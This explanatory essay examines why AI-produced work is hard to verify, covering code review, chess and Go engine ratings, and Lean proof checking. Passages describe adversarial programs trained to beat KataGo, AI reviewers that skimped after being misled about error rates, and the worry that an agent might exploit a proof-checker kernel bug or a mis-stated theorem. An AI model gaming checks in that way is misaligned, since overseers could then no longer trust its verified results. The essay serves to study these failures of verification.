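Suppose a reviewer has time to read a fifth of a report and notices 80% of the flaws in the parts she reads. If the report contains a single flaw, equally likely to be anywhere in it, she misses it 84% of the time. If the report is twice as long and she has no more time, she reads only a tenth of it and misses the flaw 92% of the time. Reading everything once would still leave a 20% chance of missing it. A second, independent reading would cut that to 4% but double the reading time.

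### What tests of a program leave out

Automated tests save much of this work because a computer can run thousands of them in the time a person takes to read a page. But the doctor's program that flags kidney failure might pass all her tests and still store patients' results where anyone can read them, if she did not think to test for that.

METR (2026) measured how much tests miss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from three projects and 47 human-written fixes that those projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which fixes came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR scored the AI fixes relative to that figure.

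Even with this allowance, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which no test had checked. The gap also affects estimates of the length of tasks a system can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

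METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable fixes, because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular fix can also reject other valid solutions, although METR's small check found wrongly rejected fixes for only 1 of 27 problems.

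Some faults in code cause problems only after it has passed its tests. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents' code changes scored 1.87 times as high as people's on a measure of redundancy, although more traditional measures showed little difference. A copied function passes the same tests as the original, but whoever fixes a bug in one has to find and fix the other. Ordinary tests can also miss security flaws, which may appear only when an attacker supplies an input that the tests do not include.

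### How people review AI-written code

Human reviewers can catch some of what tests miss, but they have had to review more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the code changes. The number of changes had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025 while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, and much of the checking had moved to AI.

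| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer, but they did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations. Both results suggest a modest amount of extra review work per change, so the growing number of changes probably matters more.

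The company did not see the rise in defects that lighter reviewing might cause. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a quick bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss slower problems such as duplicated code. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

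*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar trend in open-source AI research projects, where people were less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it.

### What it takes to check a research report

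Someone checking a research report has to follow its citations to their sources, rerun its analyses and consider what it leaves out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report written largely by AI, says that its human reviewers found references with the wrong year, quotations attributed to the wrong source and citations of papers that did not exist in the drafts. The reviewers checked every citation against the original. A search can quickly expose an invented paper, but a reviewer has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

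Many claims also have no citation to follow. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI model searched the web for evidence on the claims in one firm's human-written financial reports. It confirmed 76% of the claims, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as errors, though many of the marked errors were rounding differences or conflicts between sources. A person would still have to check about a quarter of the claims.

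A number in a report can appear in the experiment's files and still be wrong, so a checker has to find out which run produced it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the paper claimed. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

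Rerunning an analysis can take much longer than reading it. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that a team spent about 45 hours reproducing one 1996 paper by hand. Parts of the original method were ambiguous, so the team risked choosing whichever interpretation gave the published numbers. An AI system did about as well as the team, and better on some results, which suggests that AI can do much of this work when the method is clear.

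Omissions are harder to catch because there is no wrong sentence to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting it. The best AI system found 71. Eleven system configurations together found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One deletion removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

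If a paper has five such errors and the best system catches each with probability 0.71, it finds all five only 18% of the time. A paper could realistically have several errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 263 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers, more than four per paper, although they considered only 86 substantive.

### When checking costs more than producing

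*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, provides figures for both production and checking. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, by their own estimates, and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so it took about 4.5 minutes, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task when the attempt is not good enough, the expected time is:

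4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every attempt were good enough, the review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking becomes the scarce input. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge make work cheaper to automate, but human time limits how cheaply people can check it. Firms may profit from using unchecked work because other people bear part of the cost when it goes wrong. Automating junior jobs could worsen the shortage of people who can check work, since people learn to check work partly by doing it themselves.

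*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple formula for the shortage. Suppose machines can do a share m of the checking, and people have time for a share h of the rest. The share of work that gets checked is then:

m + (1 − m)h

If machines check 20% of the work and people check half of the rest, 60% is checked. If output doubles while machines still check 20% and the number of human checkers stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%. This calculation does not show how many errors are in the unchecked part, and a better system may make fewer.

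In Lijo's model, an error that reaches the user takes c minutes to deal with, and one found in time takes R minutes to repair. If a draft contains an error, the checker takes κ minutes on average to find it. She should stop when the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to κ/(c − R), because beyond that point another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. A better AI system reduces her checking time, but 0.85% of drafts still reach users with an error until the system's own error rate is lower than that.

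If a draft twice as long takes twice as long to search, κ doubles, and so does the share of drafts worth letting through with an error, which rises to 1.7%. The model may understate how hard it is to catch rare errors, because it assumes a checker is equally likely to notice an error however seldom errors occur. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking very accurate work can take more effort.

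Some evidence suggests that checking is already the bottleneck. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. If reviewing took the same fraction of the writing time as in *GDPval*, a colleague would need more than six hours to review one such day's output. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, estimate that they would need months to review what their agents wrote in a few weeks. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, so checking does not yet use up most of the gain for most scientists who save time with AI.

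Kwa (2026) tried to anticipate work with more capable AI through a two-hour game at METR, in which three researchers pretended to have systems that could complete 200-hour tasks. The players spent their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the imagined systems, and checking the work when it was near the systems' limits. Most still guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of early 2026.

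### Ways to reduce the checking

An evaluator can save time by checking a sample. Experts evaluated *Kosmos* (2025), an AI system that conducts scientific research, by judging whether a sample of statements from its reports were supported or refuted. Sampling can estimate how often a system is wrong, but it does not locate the errors in unchecked statements, and one of those may undermine the main conclusion. Showing that errors are rare also takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, an evaluator must check about 3/q drafts and find no errors. For Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, that means fully checking 352 drafts, all from the same kind of task.

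AI systems can also write tests, which makes it easy to cover many more cases. But if one system writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose it assumes that the doctor's laboratory reports a blood measurement in one unit when the laboratory uses another. Every test passes because the tests contain the same mistake as the program. More tests will not reveal a requirement that nobody mentioned, so someone who knows the laboratory has to check the expected results.

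Another approach is to make the work easier to check. Kwa expects that agents' most valuable output will be evidence that their code meets its specification, such as tests, notes on where the code implements each part of the design, or a formal proof. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the share of drafts that reach users with an error. For research papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to trace each number to the result it came from. People agreed with 78 of the 85 links it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of the numbers. Most of the others were also traceable, so a reader cannot treat an uncertified number as false. A correct link also does not show that the experiment was sound.

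AI reviewers can read everything cheaply. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper for about 30 cents, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were right. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 83% of the AI checker's objections, but they had to examine all 316 to identify the correct ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises research which found that AI code reviewers can add comments without shortening the review.

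AI reviewers differ in which errors they miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system caught about half of the planted errors in numbers and mathematics but only 9% of those in citations. Using several systems helps, as Litvak found, but not with the kinds of errors they all miss.

AI reviewers can also rely too much on what they are told about a system's accuracy. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that the system drafting them made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate.

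## Chess and Go after humans left the comparison

The rules of chess and Go determine who won, so anyone who knows them can record the result of a game without being able to play well. The results therefore remained trustworthy after machines surpassed every human who could have judged their moves.

Chess machines were first measured against people. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, recalls that the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. Levy's rating of 2380 became the level a machine had to reach. Machines rarely got to play strong humans, so designers had to forecast where they stood on the human scale. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to an account in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Kasparov saw such creativity in some of the moves that he suspected human players had intervened.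 Although he was unsure what he had faced, the score did not depend on his opinion of the moves.

### The Elo formula

The World Chess Federation adopted the rating system of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, around 1970. Each player has a number. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. After a series of games, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is larger for newcomers. With K = 10, a player expected to score 5 out of 10 who scores 7 gains 20 points. A master has a rating of about 2200 and a grandmaster about 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014.

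| Rating gap | What the weaker player can expect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point in 2 games |
| 200 | 1 point in 4.2 games |
| 400 | 1 point in 11 games |
| 800 | 1 point in 101 games |
| 1,000 | 1 point in 317 games |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chess engine is 800 or 1,000 rating points better than a grandmaster. Over 100 games, the grandmaster should score about 1 point against the weaker engine and 0.3 against the stronger, so a score of zero would be unsurprising either way. If he scores only by winning, the likely ranges of his score stop overlapping after about 2,000 games, when he should have about 20 points or about 6. If all his points come from draws, 1,000 games would be enough. An opponent as strong as one of the two possible engines could settle the question in about 50 games. No grandmaster will play 1,000 games knowing he will lose nearly all of them, so testers have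 engines play each other, as Manheim notes.

### How a rating list works

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published its first list in 1984. *SSDF* (2012), a blog post about the list, describes conditions close to those of human tournaments, in which each program has two hours for its first 40 moves, its own computer, and its own book of prepared openings.

Games between computers show only how they compare with one another. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains that the rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The scale therefore needs an anchor, such as a player whose rating is already known. SSDF used several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people. Its first settings were too high, and the Chessprogramming Wiki records that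 SSDF lowered the whole list by 49 points in 1985, then by 23, and then by 17 to 22 in 1986.

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) now cover thousands of programs. CCRL describes its method for one of its lists:

1. Testers equalise the hardware. The standard is 40 moves in 15 minutes on a particular Intel processor. A tester with a different computer times the engine Stockfish 10 on it and adjusts the allowance to match.
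2. All engines in a match use the same general opening books, which cover at most 12 moves per side. Testers switch off the engines' own books and any learning between games.
3. Each pair of engines normally plays 30 games, or 60 if the pairing is interesting. Testers avoid pairs more than about 400 points apart, where one side would win nearly everything.
4. A rating program then finds the numbers that best fit all the results together, and calculates a margin of error for each.

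In May, CCRL (2026) published ratings for 2,782 chess programs in blitz games, which last a few minutes. The ratings were based on 1,961,809 games and did not require anyone to judge individual moves. Stockfish 17.1 led with 3792 ± 10 points, ahead of Torch v4 with 3785 ± 14. The list gives an 83% chance that Stockfish is the stronger program.

### What the numbers do not mean

Stockfish's rating of 3792 and Carlsen's 2882 come from separate pools of players, so it is invalid to subtract one from the other and conclude that Carlsen could expect about 1 point in 190 games. The pools are linked only by old games that people played against much weaker engines, followed by long chains of games between engines, and errors accumulate along the chain. SSDF set the level of its ratings with human games in the 1980s. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) put the engine Lc0 at 3610, about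 700 points above any human rating.

The strength that a human rating represents can also change over time. If every player improved equally, all their ratings would stay the same, so a 2500 player in one decade may not be as strong as a 2500 player in another. Regan notes that even the ratings of the World Chess Federation and the national federations have drifted apart, although many people play in both systems.

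Ratings also depend on how they are calculated. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, compares the CCRL and CEGT engine rating lists. The two roughly agree near 3500 points, but CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher for engines at the level of strong amateurs. Kaufman attributes the gap to the lists' different rating programs and suspects that the correct ratings lie between the two.

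Lopsided results make the problem worse. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated chess engines that AI agents had written. One engine, which lost 54 of its 68 games, was rated 686 by one method and 1,373 by another. A second engine lost all 50 of its games, and the first method rated it −3,235. That estimate had no lower bound, because a player who always loses could be any distance behind. Likewise, an engine that wins every game against humans could be any distance ahead of them.

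### Draws at the top

Strong engines seldom beat each other from an ordinary opening. In the CCRL blitz list, most of the leading engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) had Stockfish play itself at three increasing strength settings and found draw rates of 1.1%, 12.8% and 16.2%. The much stronger AlphaZero drew 98% of 10,000 games against itself at one minute a move, according to *Fairer Chess* (2021).

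Frequent draws shrink the rating gap between engines. Suppose the better of two engines wins 8 games in 100, loses 2 and draws 90. It scores 53%, a lead of 21 rating points. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass suggests replaying drawn games until somebody wins. If the wins and losses kept the same proportions, the engine would then score 80%, a lead of 241 points. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to single games and the second to games replayed until one engine wins.

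Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, even a perfect player could not score much more than half against an engine that rarely makes a losing mistake. Match scores would then be close to saturated as a measure of strength, although the rules would still determine who won each game.

In correspondence chess, players may spend days or weeks on a move and can usually consult engines, and about 95% of games between the top players end in draws. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, explains that elite ratings stagnated under the Elo system and no longer separated the best players well. Glickman's replacement, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted in 2023, estimates the chance of a draw separately and lets it rise with the players' strength.

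As a simpler remedy, engine testers often start games from openings that favour one side and have the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If the better engine wins with the favoured side and draws with the other, it scores 1.5 points out of 2, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. From a balanced opening, the same two engines might have drawn both games. The larger gap is real, but its size depends on the openings the testers chose.

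### Engines as judges of people

Chess engines now evaluate the moves of grandmasters. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) describes using engines to analyse human games in bulk. In this case, the evaluator plays better than the people it evaluates.

Computers have complete answer keys for chess positions with few pieces. Regan describes how Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, calculated every position in which a king and queen face a king and rook. Players had taken for granted that the defending rook must stay near its king. The tables showed that the rook could often move away and avoid capture for up to 31 moves. In 1978, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against perfect defence within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. Browne failed, studied the ending at length, and captured the rook on move 50 when he tried again. Tables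 now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including one that takes 545 moves to win.

These tables also make it possible to evaluate an engine without comparing it with other players. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) did something similar in Go by testing a leading program on endgame puzzles that another program could solve exactly. But most positions in either game are far too complex to solve, so an engine's evaluation of them is only a strong player's estimate.

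### Ratings in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that a successor trained only by playing itself beat the version that beat Lee 100–0. Its chart rates that version at about 3,700 points, a later one named Master at about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000. *truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans.

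Taken alone, a 100–0 score shows with 95% confidence that the gap is at least about 600 points, but sets no upper limit. Evidence for the rest of the gap of over 1,400 points has to come from games against programs of intermediate strength. A different pool gives very different ratings. *5-year retrospective of AI* (Fairbairn, 2021) discusses a list that rated the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo at 3831, the AlphaGo version that beat Lee at 3739 and Master at 3665. Master was therefore about 1,100 points ahead of its predecessor on one scale and 74 points behind it on the other. Fairbairn observed that a human rating had passed AlphaGo's, but this does not mean Shin would have beaten the program.

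KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public, has its own rating scale, based on more than 2.1 million games that volunteers' computers have played between its successive versions. According to KataGo's website, the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because the versions play only each other. The versions also get equal amounts of search instead of equal time, which favours large, slow ones. The forum discussion *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* lists one older version at about 13,227, a rating that cannot be compared with any human's.

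*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tried to place KataGo on the human Elo scale. The paper started with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. It assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, which put the program about 400 points above him. It then used games between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with KataGo, and extrapolated to different amounts of search. The paper estimated that KataGo would have a rating of about 4,500 if it examined roughly 500 positions before each move, over 600 points above the best human.

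The first link is weak, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because 20 wins out of 20 support only a win rate of at least 83%, or a lead of at least about 280 points. The chain also assumes that strength is transitive (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C), which their own experiments contradicted.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained programs purely to beat KataGo. The first exploited a scoring loophole by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The computer rules counted stray stones that human players would normally agree were dead. KataGo had trained under those rules, so the losses were legitimate, but they showed little about how well it understood the game.

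The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. Its training used 14% as much computing as KataGo's. These are its results against the ordinary KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games the adversary won |
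|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred positions. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but the adversary still won well over half of them.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, human amateurs easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

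People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A rating averages results against the opponents in the pool, and none of them played this way. KataGo's developers rate each version against varied opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but those opponents are other versions of KataGo. If they share a blind spot, none of them will exploit it, just as a judge overlooks the mistakes it would make itself.

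### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. Later versions resisted the original adversary, but after further training it won 47% of games against one of them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

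| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training from positions that show the trick, 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| The same, 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers | 81% | 512 |
| The same, against the last of those attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program built on a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

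Most of the attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily counter once they know about it. The 91% attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Learning to resist one known attack also took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The last defence used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. KataGo began switching to transformers in August 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests this change alone will not remove the weakness.

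Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the experiments did not include chess engines. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says his team now calls such programs "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls them superhuman on average but not in the worst case.

The search for these weaknesses worked because the rules, rather than anyone's judgement, decided who won each game. An attacker could learn from its wins without knowing why it had won. If a strong engine had judged the moves instead, it would probably have missed the attack. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

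## Proofs that human referees cannot check

A mathematical proof either follows from the axioms by valid steps or it does not, and opinion doesn't change the answer, just as it doesn't change who won a game of chess or Go. But checking a proof takes more work than recognizing a checkmate, because a mathematician has to read the argument. Journals send proofs to referees, experts who check the argument and recommend whether to publish it. Long before modern AI, there were some proofs that referees could not fully check.

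### Three proofs that strained their referees

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. A computer then ruled out all of these arrangements in more than a thousand hours of calculation. No person could repeat that calculation by hand, so anyone who wanted to check it had to write another program.

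In 1998, Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The 99% was a judgement, and more reading would not have raised it much, because the remaining doubt was about the calculations they could not check.

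Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could verify every step. The project finished in 2014. It took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Georges Gonthier had completed a similar verification of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

In these two cases, the difficulty was the amount of calculation, but Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was hard because of its ideas. The conjecture is that when a + b = c and the three numbers share no factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. (In 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, so c is slightly larger.) Mochizuki posted about 500 pages in 2012, using a theory he had developed that few others could follow. In 2018,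 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one key step had a serious gap. He replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal run by his institute published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker such as Lean takes the referee's job of verifying the steps and gives it to a program:

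1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a formal language, using definitions from a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 proved theorems.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language. They can use any tools they like to find it.
3. Lean expands the proof into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by one of a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

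Readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, because a bad argument fails at step 4, but they do have to trust the kernel, and kernels have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner went further and built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

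### A mis-stated theorem

A kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because, although Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, nobody can prove it, and somebody will eventually ask why.

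It is worse when a mistake makes a hard theorem easy. The Erdős–Straus conjecture holds that for every whole number n above 2 there are three different whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n greater than 2, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, where x is a positive whole number. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture was still open in August 2026. Suppose someone enters it in Lean using natural numbers throughout. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For any n above 4, the choice of 2, 3 and 4 now works, because it gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 or 4, the left side rounds to 1, and 1, 2 and 3 give 1 = 1 + 0 + 0. The kernel would correctly accept this as a proof, and a famous problem would appear to have a two-line solution. Stating the equation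 in fractions fixes this, but a reader first has to notice the problem.

Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such errors when the statement is short, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of new definitions. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false. But a successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier, like the rounded fractions.

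A Lean proof may also not match the written proof it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this is the case for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper also proves that no general method can guarantee faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Many individual translations can still be faithful. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the Lean proof uses a different argument from the written one. But the Lean check then gives no assurance that the written argument is correct, which matters to readers who want to rely on it or adapt it.

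### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so by that count it fully solved roughly 6%.

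The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, and an attempt to formalise the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

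Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, a rate below 1%. But that rate reflects only the errors somebody had found, and few people can read these papers. Some also depend on one another. The release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) uses two other new results from the same release, so an undetected mistake in either could make it wrong too.

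By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42%. Even these figures overstate how much Lean had confirmed. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked many of the other Lean statements against the papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect them to fail that check.

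The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the clues can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve. The conjecture implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new.

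A commenter quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) described most or all of the papers in the release as hard to read even for specialists. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The commenter wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof made with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A referee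 who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had proposed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library had answered all four (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
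| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | They isolated the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that the proved theorem was identical. |
| Could it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof, including two that are themselves formally verified. |

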